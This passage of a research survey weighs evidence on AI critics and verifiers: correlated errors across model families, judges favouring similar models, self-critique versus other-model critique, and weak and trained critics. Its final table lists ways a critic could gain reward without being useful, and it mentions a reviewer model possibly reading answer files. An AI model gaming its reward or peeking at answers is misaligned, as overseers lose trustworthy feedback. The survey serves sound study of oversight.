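Gains are also smaller when the solver is accurate, because it has less room to improve. The better verifier from the example accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. When it is paired with a solver that is right 90% of the time, the gain drops from 21.8 points to 6.4. A strong model that verifies itself is checking an accurate solver, while the cross-family average includes many weak solvers, which make more errors and probably more obvious ones. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from which solvers were checked. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because Jin and colleagues adjusted for how convincing each generator's errors were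 and still found that models favour their own.

The family labels also separate some models that share ancestry. All four models in the "DeepSeek" family are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its R1 model, and a pretrained model and the chat model built on it count as different families. If common ancestry causes shared errors, treating these related models as different families should have made the cross-family advantage look smaller than it is.

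Gains also depended on the type of task, and were larger in mathematics, 3SAT (a logic problem) and Sudoku than on questions of fact. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits. Checking a claim about chemistry takes much the same knowledge as making it, so a second model helps only if it has knowledge the first lacks.

### When models agree on a wrong answer

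The evidence on how often different models know different things is discouraging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The average was about 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked randomly among the three wrong options.

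On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, 349 models answered harder questions, most with ten options. The rate there was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance, and every pair of models exceeded the chance rate.

A critic can solve the question itself and compare answers. If it makes the same mistake as the generator, it accepts the wrong answer. If it makes a different mistake, it correctly rejects the generator's answer but may recommend another wrong one. At the HELM rate, such a critic would catch all of the generator's wrong answers on questions it solves correctly, but would accept about six in ten when both models are wrong.

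Kim and colleagues then looked at which models agreed most often when both were wrong. On HELM, coming from the same company raised the expected agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, while raising both models' accuracy from average to one standard deviation above it added about 13.5. On Hugging Face, the effects were closer in size, at roughly 7 points for the same company, 8 for the same base architecture and 5 for the same increase in accuracy. More accurate models therefore agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Some pairs agreed for no apparent reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

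Some of these shared errors may reflect faulty test questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) studied how 37 models answered MMLU-Pro, a test with over 12,000 questions, and found that every pair agreed on wrong options far more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, but they are a reason for caution with the highest agreement rates, because accurate models will agree with one another when the key is wrong.

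Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such similarity affects judgement. They started from a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1 - s}{1 - s_0}$$

Here $s$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $s_0$ is the share expected from their accuracies alone. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so $s_0$ is 82%. If $s$ is actually 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the models' probabilities as well as their final choices.

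Nine judge models then marked free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, which was scored against the correct answers, Qwen2.5 7B got 41% and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%. A critic from another developer may therefore also be lenient if it tends to make the same mistakes.

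Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as capability increased, even though they compared only models from different developers. They did train some student models, but on a weaker model's labels rather than on critiques. The students gained more when their errors differed more from the weaker model's. All of this evidence is correlational, and most of it comes from multiple-choice questions, which allow far fewer different mistakes than an essay or a program does.

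### Is another family different enough?

Lu and colleagues found that verifiers from other model families help more, while Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share many errors. Both can be true, because errors can correlate less across families than within them and still correlate strongly. The size of that difference matters to someone choosing a critic.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether models from different families accept the same false claims, using 15 open models from five families that judged whether fixed claims were true. For this comparison they used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true, instead of the models' written verdicts. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors, with an average correlation of 0.26 against 0.36 within families. But they still jointly accepted 8.9%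 of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second kind of probe, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

The joint-miss formula explains why the benefit is so small. When Gorbett and colleagues restricted the first comparison to families with more than one model, the first term, the overlap expected by chance, was 4.9% within families and 5.1% across them. Only the second term fell, from 4.9% to 3.8%. Similarly, for the invented critics from the start, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces joint misses from 28% to 25.6%. Keeping it at 0.5 but replacing the second critic with one that misses 30% of faults reduces them to about 23%.

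Individual pairs varied far more than the family averages, jointly accepting between 0.5% and 29% of false claims. A developer would do better to test particular pairs on a sample of the real task than to pick a critic just because it comes from another company. The claims in this study came from existing datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model checks another's answers.

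In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had four models read the same evidence about 300 claims and decide whether it supported each claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. The two models with the most similar errors came from different families. Error consistency was 0.78 between Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, but 0.52 between the 27B and 9B versions of Qwen 3.5. Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

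Both larger models often labeled the evidence insufficient to decide a claim. For example, one claim named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. Both larger models labeled it insufficient, while the 9B model and the human annotators accepted it.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure closer to critique. Some models proposed quotations for or against a claim, and an auditor decided what each quotation established without being told what it was meant to show. The procedure then issued a verdict or abstained. A Gemma auditor did not share fewer errors with the 27B Qwen judge than a 27B Qwen auditor did, contrary to the researchers' expectation. When the judge was wrong and the procedure issued a verdict, that verdict was also wrong in 32 of 59 cases with the Gemma auditor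 and 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor.

The 27B judge did best when paired with a procedure that used the smaller Qwen model, the 9B, as auditor. Replacing the judge's verdicts wherever this procedure reached one raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 186 of 300, but the 9B model also got 186 right as a judge on its own. The large model too often failed to commit to a verdict on this task, and the small one made up for that. The models also ran with their written reasoning switched off, and with prompts that the team had developed on the 9B model.

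Leading models also differ in strictness on open-ended work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares models that check an agent's work against a list of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 was strict about code and often treated optional conditions as requirements. These percentages are not comparable with the 60% from HELM, because overlap depends on how often each model errs, but they suggest that strong models can differ considerably when judging a long piece of work.

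A second critic may not add new knowledge if it differs from the first mainly in being stricter. A stricter critic flags more real faults and more imaginary ones, and a developer could get some of the same effect by telling the first critic to be stricter.

### A second review of the same work

The experiment closest to critique used written reviews instead of verdicts. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the 30 artifacts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for his earlier study, with their 150 planted errors. He added reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

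A single review by GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.3%, against 28.6% for a single review by Claude in a fresh session, but the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, so a different model is not always a better reviewer.

The results for two reviews were more favourable to mixing models:

| Two reviews | Planted errors matched |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
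| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The 14-point difference is statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.006, 95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points). But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 artifacts where all the necessary reviews succeeded, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76. That gain of 4.1 points could easily be chance (adjusted p = 0.18). Song therefore cannot tell whether the mixed pair did well because the models differed or because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer.

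The individual reviews also varied in quality, which further complicates the headline comparison. Claude's three rounds of review matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, so its best round could only be paired with a weaker Claude round. GPT-5.4 matched 64 in the round that Song paired with Claude's best. Other combinations of rounds gave 44.7% to 56.7% for mixed pairs and 30.0% to 42.7% for Claude alone. Mixing still looks better across these combinations, but the published comparison uses the most favourable figure for both mixed pairs and Claude alone.

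The counts also let us estimate how much the two models' misses overlap. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, which leaves 65 that neither found. If the misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 64% of the errors instead of 56.7%. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.31, which is well above zero but low enough that GPT-5.4 found 29 errors Claude missed.

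Two problems with the earlier study's records also affect this one: Song had to exclude a run, and some reviews were in English although the matching program expects Korean. The language problem affected 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first round. Song also left out 14 failed calls to outside models, and the remaining Claude reviews survive only as transcriptions, without the raw output. No one checked the matching program's decisions by hand. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. He found no sign that the model had read the answers, but could not rule it out.

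Song also tried the two-review comparison on public data from another benchmark, with older models. Two reviews from different models found 0.5 points more than two from the same model, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The tasks and models differed so much that he does not count this as a failed replication, but it doesn't support the 14-point gain either.

When Song added a further review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of errors found rose only from 56.7% to 58.0%. Correlation between critics generally limits how much a large panel can add. A standard formula, used in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), says that $k$ checks with correlation $\rho$ carry as much information as $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent ones, so eight checks with a correlation of 0.53 are worth about 1.7. Xin's correlation is for one rule-based checker marking eight answers to the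 same problem, so it is not an estimate for critics. But Kohli (2026), cited by Gorbett and colleagues, found that a panel of nine leading language-model judges carried only about two votes' worth of independent information.

The kind of work mattered more than the number of reviewers. On code, Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session had an F1 score of 40.7%, higher than any outside reviewer's. On tutorials it scored 24.5%, while the outside reviewers scored between 30.1% and 42.1%. Song did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and each category had only ten artifacts. If the pattern holds, a developer might use self-critique for code and an outside critic for prose.

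Outside reviewers also raised false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge. Song sorted the false alarms by keyword, without checking the sorting by hand, and attributed 187 of 1,995 to this cause. In 136 of those, the reviewer objected that some feature or tool did not exist, typically one connected with the model that had written the text. If the reviser acts on such a comment, it will delete a correct statement, and the student will train on an answer that the critique made worse.

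## Does the critic need to be stronger than the model it criticises?

Some outside reviewers in Song's study objected to true statements because they knew less than the writer. A stronger critic should make that mistake less often and find more real faults. But the model being criticised can also improve just by learning a stronger critic's answers, and much of the evidence does not separate that effect from the benefit of better criticism.

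### Feedback from GPT-4

In 2023, many open models were trained in two stages. A pretrained model first learned to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained on feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The second stage often brought large gains. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that these gains had more to do with the weak answers used in the first stage than with how well AI feedback works.

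They distinguished two jobs that a strong model can do. A *teacher* writes example answers for the pretrained model to imitate, and a *critic* gives feedback. The researchers took about 46,000 requests from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and put several pretrained models through the same procedure:

1. The pretrained model trains on the teacher's answers to 10% of the requests. (Further examples of this kind brought little improvement.)
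2. For each remaining request, the critic sees one answer from the teacher and one from the newly fine-tuned model, and picks the better one.
3. The fine-tuned model trains on these pairs with DPO.

For comparison, they skipped the feedback and fine-tuned the same pretrained models on a teacher's answers to all the requests. A judge then compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. The judge was the same model as the critic and used the same prompt, so it should have favoured models trained on the critic's feedback.

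When GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in step 1 and GPT-4 was the critic, feedback could raise the win rate by more than 10 percentage points, although Llama 7B gained much less. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers, without feedback, did as well or better for every pretrained model. When GPT-4 did both jobs, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

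The prompt in this experiment told the critics to name the better answer without explaining why, so the results don't show whether written critiques would have helped more. There is some reason to think they might have. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the weakness of preference labels with an artificial problem in which a model chooses among 100 actions of different value. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Labels on pairs of the student's choices improve the student, but imitating the teacher works better because those pairs contain almost nothing as good as the teacher's choices. A written critique is less limited, because it can lead the reviser to an answer that it would hardly ever have produced unprompted.

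Still, the experiment suggests a test for any claim about a strong critic. If the developer is free to train on the strong model's own answers, that model's critiques are worth collecting only if they improve the weaker model beyond what training on the answers would achieve.

### Separating the critique from the answer

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, made that comparison with written critiques. The model to be improved answers a question. A stronger model criticises the answer and also writes the revision. The weaker model then trains on the revision with its own first answer and the critique in its context:

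$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y'_t \mid x,\, y,\, c,\, y'_{<t})$$

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning on revisions, this trains the student to produce the revision given the first answer $y$ and the critique $c$. In use, the student receives only the request $x$, and the researchers hope that what it learned about correcting answers carries over.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote critiques and revisions for Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 questions. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests and three tests of general reasoning.

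| What the 8B model trained on | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 41.3 | 29.9 |
| The 70B model's answers to the questions | 43.7 | 31.9 |
| The 70B model's critiques, as text to reproduce | 41.5 | 32.4 |
| The 70B model's revisions, with answer and critique in context | 46.9 | 36.7 |

The setup in the last row scores 3.2 points higher than plain distillation in mathematics. About 2 of those points come from a single test, AMC23, where the difference is four of 40 problems. With a different pair of models, a 3B student and a 32B critic, the advantage was 4.4 points in mathematics and zero in general reasoning.

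The stronger model wrote all the training answers in both of these rows, but the answers differed because it wrote one set before seeing the student's attempt and the other after criticising that attempt. To isolate the effect of the critique, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues kept the first answers and revisions fixed for about 10,000 problems and changed only the critique text. Each figure is an average of three runs.

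| Critique in the training context | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the student's own error | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| The same generic sentence every time | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| About some other problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

A model therefore learns something from a relevant critique that it does not learn from the strong model's answers alone, but the effect is modest. The critique's 5-point lead over the generic sentence on AMC23 is two problems, and its 4.4-point lead on AIME is between one and two. In a separate test, the researchers removed the critique from the context altogether and report "relative drops of up to 114%" on AMC23. No score can fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means that the full method scored about twice as high. This apparently much larger effect may not be due to the critique's content, because the test does not separate that content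 from the mere presence of some text in its place, and in the controlled test a generic sentence produced most of the gain.

A relevant critique can also contain the solution. In one published training example, the student has to calculate the mass of some nitride ions from their number of electrons, but it divides by 7 electrons per ion instead of 10. The critique explains this mistake and works through the calculation to the final mass. The student also makes a tenfold multiplication error, which the critique doesn't mention. The omission does no harm here because the strong model writes the revision. If the student had revised its own answer, it would have had to find the second error itself or copy the critic's figures.

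*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a way to control for this. Its critic normally ends the feedback with the reference answer. One variant leaves out that line and drops any comment containing the reference answer, unless the student had already written that answer. A second gives the answer without the critique, and a third gives only a statement that the student's solution contains errors and should be redone. Comparing students trained on each version would show how much of the improvement comes from the answer, the critique and the instruction to try again.

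Using a stronger critic made little difference in one experiment. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with critiques and revisions from either Claude Sonnet 3.7 or S1.1-32B, an open model they describe as significantly weaker. The student averaged 50.4 with Claude and 49.0 with S1.1. Two extra problems on AMC23 and two on AIME account for the whole difference, and the student trained with S1.1 did as well or better on the three larger tests. However, both critics were far stronger than the student was before training, so the result is better evidence of how much strength is enough than of whether the critic needs to be stronger at all.

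### When the strong model only comments

It is easier to assess stronger models as critics when the original model does all the rewriting. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, though without training any students. They used 13 open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters, and each model acted as critic for every model, including itself, making 169 pairs. In each pair, the generator attempted a problem. If a checking program found the answer wrong, the critic commented and the generator tried again, up to ten attempts in all. The critics were told not to reveal the final answer, and in the main experiment they did not know it.

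The four problem sets were olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), linguistic puzzles (Linguini), and grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples (ARC-AGI-1). The table gives the average share of problems solved within ten attempts.

| Problems | Retry with no feedback | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best critic for each generator |
|---|---|---|---|
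| Omni-MATH | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Codeforces | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Linguini | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

Much of the apparent learning from feedback is just the effect of more attempts. Self-critique added 4 or 5 points beyond the gain from retrying in mathematics and programming, and almost nothing on the linguistic puzzles. The larger gain on ARC-AGI-1 is doubtful because nearly half of it comes from one model, Gemma 4 31B. Before any feedback, that model got 10.5% of its first attempts right in the retry condition and 53.3% in the self-critique condition, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

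The averages also combine gains for some models with losses for others. On Omni-MATH, self-critique raised Qwen 3.5 9B's score from 34.4% to 62.9% but lowered the score of GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 67.8% to 61.5%. Meta's Llama models did not improve with self-critique on these problems.

The best critic did much better than self-critique on average, but the last column overstates its performance because Cupiał and colleagues chose the best of 13 results after seeing them. The checking program also identified wrong answers, so a critic could give poor advice but could not approve a wrong answer. In many real settings, noticing that something is wrong is the hardest part of the critic's job.

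Models that solved more problems were not always better critics. Cupiał and colleagues ranked the models by how many problems each solved at the first attempt and checked whether that order predicted how well they did as critics. The average rank correlation ran from 0.21 in mathematics to 0.53 in programming, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. In 30% to 41% of comparisons between two critics, the generator did better with the critic that solved fewer problems.

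Gemma 4 26B was the best critic for ten of the 13 generators on Omni-MATH, including GPT-OSS 120B, even though it solved only about 24% of the problems at its first attempt and GPT-OSS 120B solved about 55%. But the first attempt probably understates Gemma's ability. With its own feedback, Gemma reached 67.2% after ten attempts, compared with 61.5% for GPT-OSS 120B, and Cupiał and colleagues warn that a very large jump on the second attempt can come from formatting problems. Some of the "weaker" critics in these comparisons may therefore be strong models that scored badly at first.

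Size matters even less when a model is trained specifically to criticise. One such critic with 8 billion parameters has beaten a critic with 120 billion. A strong model can still supply useful examples for this training. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) found that training a model on critiques written by DeepSeek-R1 produced a better critic than training it on its own critiques.

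### Is the limit in the advice or in its use?

A good critique helps only if the generator can follow it when revising. Across all 169 pairs, Cupiał and colleagues could predict between 80% and 96% of the variation in improvement from the generator alone, depending on the problems, and between 1% and 13% from the critic alone.

These shares depend on which models are in the sample. Several of the generators were so small that no advice helped them much on the harder problems, and including them makes the generator look more important. A developer usually has a particular model to improve and can choose only the critic. For a fixed generator, switching from the worst critic to the best raised the share of problems solved substantially, by an average of 9 to 16 percentage points.

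Other studies also found that the model receiving feedback matters. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), larger models made better use of critiques than smaller ones. Sharma and colleagues found something similar with preference labels when they trained two models on preferences over their own answers and over each other's. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with preferences over its own answers and 68.5% with preferences over Llama 7B's. Llama 7B stayed at 45.0% with its own and rose only to 47.6% with Mistral's.

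A strong critic helped weak generators far more than strong ones. On Omni-MATH, Llama 8B solved 20.7% of the problems with its own feedback and 51.8% with feedback from Gemma 4 26B. For Gemma 4 31B, the best critic raised the figure only from 71.5% to 72.9%. The obvious explanation is that a strong critic's feedback contains information that a weak generator lacks, which brings back the problem of borrowed answers. With Gemma 4 26B as the generator, Cupiał and colleagues used another model to check for comments that gave the solution away, and it flagged no more than 5%. But a comment can solve most of the problem without stating the final answer. In their published example from ARC-AGI-1, the critic lists the exact rotation that applies to each of four shapes. That is the whole rule of the puzzle, so the generator only has to draw the grid.

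When Cupiał and colleagues gave the critics the correct answers, the share of linguistic puzzles solved rose from 19.5% to 46.3% in a setup that used only Gemma 4 models. The improvement in mathematics was much smaller. Critics' lack of knowledge was evidently a serious limit on the puzzles, and a reference answer could make up for it without a stronger model.

Critics given the correct answer still differ in quality. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* tested several critics on wrong solutions by the small model Qwen3 1.7B. The researchers told each critic that the solution was wrong and gave it a correct one for comparison. They then counted how often the critic quoted a passage within five sentences of a known error.

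| Critic | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26% | 22% | 27% |
| Qwen3 1.7B (self-critique) | 20% | 18% | 21% |

Part of the gap comes from inaccurate quoting. The smallest model often paraphrased when it should have quoted, and only 64% to 77% of its quotations matched the text, compared with at least 95% for GPT-5.2. But it also failed in more basic ways. In one puzzle about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, it listed five supposed errors in its own solution, said each one was correct, and then copied the reference answer.

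In a separate training experiment with a larger student, Olmo 3 7B, a strong critic had a much smaller advantage. After 100 training steps on 320 logic puzzles, the student solved 56.7% of a set of larger puzzles without critiques, 59.3% with its own critiques and 60.6% with critiques from GPT-5 mini. The last two figures differ by about four puzzles out of 300, so the stronger critic may have had no real advantage. All the critics also saw the correct solution, which removes much of what a stronger model would normally contribute.

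### Equal critics

There is very little evidence on critics that are only as capable as the generator. Song's comparison of Claude and GPT-5.4 as reviewers comes close, but it involved only 30 pieces of work, and nobody revised them. The large studies of models from different families measured verdicts rather than revisions.

The best available figures come from Cupiał and colleagues, who did not set out to answer this question. Three of their models have between 26 and 31 billion parameters: Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. With four sets of problems, that gives twelve cases. In three of them the model's own feedback was the best available. In four, the best critic was a smaller model from another family. The remaining five, where it was a model of similar size from the other family, are these:

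| Generator | Problems | Own feedback | Best critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Codeforces | 81.4% | 86.7% (Gemma 4 26B) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Linguini | 31.0% | 34.3% (Gemma 4 31B) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | ARC-AGI-1 | 69.2% | 76.0% (Gemma 4 26B) |
| Gemma 4 26B | Linguini | 16.0% | 26.7% (Qwen 3.5 27B) |
| Gemma 4 31B | ARC-AGI-1 | 74.8% | 75.5% (Qwen 3.5 27B) |

These are the cases in which an equal critic did best, so the gains are larger than a developer could expect from choosing an equal critic in advance. Across all twelve cases, the best critic of any kind beat self-critique by a median of only 1.5 points. The three models are also only roughly matched in size, since Gemma 4 26B uses about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, and they started from different accuracies.

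I take these numbers to mean that once a generator can criticise itself competently, a separate critic of the same standard helps on some tasks and not on others. I would read them the same way for any three strong models. Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models agree more often on wrong answers also supports this reading.

### Weaker critics

A critic that is worse at a task than the generator can still improve the generator's answers. Suppose the first answers are right with probability $A$, and that revision corrects a share $r$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $b$ of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

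$$(1-A)\,r - A\,b$$

The critic's own score on the task affects this expression only through $r$ and $b$. If the generator is right 60% of the time, a critic that leads it to correct 20% of its errors and spoil 5% of its right answers adds 8 points of accuracy and removes 3. If the generator is right 90% of the time, the same critic adds 2 points and removes 4.5, so the answers get worse. As the generator improves, a weak critic therefore stays useful only if it raises fewer false alarms or the generator ignores more of them.

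Many faults are easier to notice than to avoid. If a user asks for a long answer without any commas, a large model may still let one slip in, and a small model that could never have written the answer can point to it. Less specific comments can work too. A suggestion to check a boundary case sends the generator back to a step that it may well be able to do correctly. The word "Wait" in Tsui's experiments was an extreme example. Neither kind of comment helps when both the generator and the critic lack the relevant knowledge.

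*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* first tests the idea without any training. The strong model answers, the weak model comments, and the strong model revises.

| Strong model | Weak critic | Test | Strong model alone | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | IFEval | 61.61% | 72.11% |
| Phi-4 14B | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | GPQA Diamond | 50.51% | 51.99% |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 1.7B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.67% | 75.00% |

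The gain is large on IFEval, where the requests contain requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit. It is small on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the gain is two more problems out of 60. This is roughly what one would expect if weak critics mostly catch obvious faults.

But the experiment has no condition in which the strong model revises without a critique, or after its own. Cupiał and colleagues found that retrying alone can account for much of the improvement, so some of the 10.5-point gain on IFEval may not be due to the weak model. Accuracy on IFEval also rose, from 61.61% without revision to 68.29%, when the researchers reused, where available, critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. Many requests probably had no such critique to reuse, so this doesn't show that bad advice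 helps, but it does reduce the share of the gain that good advice could explain.

The training method, on-policy critique distillation, turns the weak model's comments into training data as follows:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each request.
2. The weak model comments on each answer.
3. The strong model writes a trial revision with the comment in view.
4. A first filter checks whether the trial revision is correct.
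5. A second filter checks whether the comment is relevant and useful as guidance. A revision can be right by luck, especially on multiple-choice questions, and the first filter would then let an empty comment through.
6. If both filters pass, the strong model trains by self-distillation on its original answer, with the comment as the added context.
7. The updated model writes new answers, with new errors, and the weak model comments on those.

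The trial revision only tests the comment, and the model never trains on its text. A comment that spoils a right answer fails the first filter, so it mainly wastes computation. In the formula above, the filters remove most of the harm from $b$, so a weak critic only has to be helpful some of the time.

For IFEval, Phi-4-mini again criticised Phi-4 14B, and average accuracy rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74%. The improvement looks solid because all 13 evaluations during training were above the starting point, and the last was 68.69%. For science questions, the pretrained Qwen3 1.7B criticised the pretrained Qwen3 4B on 129 training questions. Accuracy on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67% but fell to 39.26% by the end of training, and the average over the ten evaluations was about 40.5%. The researchers picked both peaks using the same questions on which they report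 the results, which overstates the improvement when accuracy fluctuates during training.

The researchers had first fine-tuned the critic in the IFEval experiment on 2,500 examples of instructions and responses, so it was not an ordinary small model either. A more serious limit is that applying the first filter requires knowing which revisions are correct. The filter would therefore be unavailable on tasks too hard for the supervisor to judge, although the paper presents weak critics as a way to supervise models on such tasks. Where correct answers are available, a developer could instead train directly on the revisions that pass, or reward the model for right answers. The training experiments include neither of these alternatives, nor do they include a student trained on its own critiques under the same filters.

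*Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares training on a weaker model's revisions with reinforcement learning from a plain reward. The pretrained model Qwen3-8B-Base received the correct answers and wrote revisions for the stronger Qwen3-8B, which trained on them alongside its own attempts. The stronger model's average score rose by 12.3 points to 65.55%. Reinforcement learning without the revisions reached 63.75%, so the revisions added about 1.8 points.

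## What does training a model as a critic add?

The comments in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* became training data only after filters had removed the bad ones. A developer can also train the critic so that more of its comments are good before filtering. This requires either good critiques for the model to imitate or a way to score its critiques. Scoring is difficult because the value of a critique depends on what the reviser does with it.

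### Learning from example critiques

The first trained critics were language models fine-tuned on critiques written by people, an approach that *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces to work from 2022. OpenAI trained CriticGPT (2024) to critique computer code, using human feedback on its critiques. People first inserted errors into the programs, so the trainers knew which faults a critique should mention.

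Human critiques are expensive, so many later projects trained their critics to imitate GPT-4, and the critics learned GPT-4's mistakes too. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, MultiCritique, that merges critiques from several models to reduce these mistakes. Four models, including GPT-4, separately criticised about 32,100 answers. GPT-4 then sorted every point into one of seven quality categories, combined the sound points, and corrected or dropped the rest. The researchers did not let the models discuss the answers, because in early tests one model's critique easily influenced another's.

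A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the merged critiques and then by reinforcement learning scored 75.66% on CriticBench, a test of critique. GPT-4 scored 78.75%, and other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters averaged 55.58%. Merging should help when the models miss different faults, as Claude and GPT-5.4 did in Song's experiment. But GPT-4 made the final decision here, so a fault that only the other three models found would be left out if GPT-4 judged that it didn't exist.

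A model trained to imitate critiques can also learn to judge answers without learning to improve them. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 critiques from a 32B reasoning model, kept only those with a correct verdict, and fine-tuned two 14B models on them. Each critic then commented on the answers its original version gave to problems from the 2025 AIME.

| Generator | Critic | Correct verdicts | Right answers after revision |
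|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B (14.4% right at first) | Itself, untrained | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Fine-tuned copy | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B (49.2% right at first) | Itself, untrained | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | Fine-tuned copy | 78.9% | 51.4% |

The fine-tuned critics gave more correct verdicts, but the revisions hardly changed. When the researchers read the critiques, they found correct verdicts that rested on superficial or mistaken reasoning, and suggestions that were vague or just restated the problem. A verdict accuracy of 80.6% may also be lower than a critic would get by rejecting every answer. Qwen2.5 gets 85.6% of these problems wrong, so such a critic would have scored 85.6% if the test answers had the same mix.

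### What earns the reward?

In reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own critiques and learns from the rewards they receive. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the critic writes several critiques of the same answer, and each receives a reward. The method subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

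For example, if four critiques earn rewards of 8, 6, 6 and 4, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the middle two alone. What the critic learns therefore depends on what the reward measures. In the doctor's note example, a useful critique would tell model A that the self-signed absence form is false. The table shows how a critic could earn four kinds of reward without pointing that out.

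| What earns the reward | A critique that earns it without being useful |
|---|---|
| A critique that reads well | Several polished points about tone and layout |
| A correct verdict | "This answer is unacceptable, because the form has no date" |
| A better revision | "Please improve this", after which model A notices the false form unaided |
| An improvement that the critique caused | A request for a warmer greeting, which model A adds |

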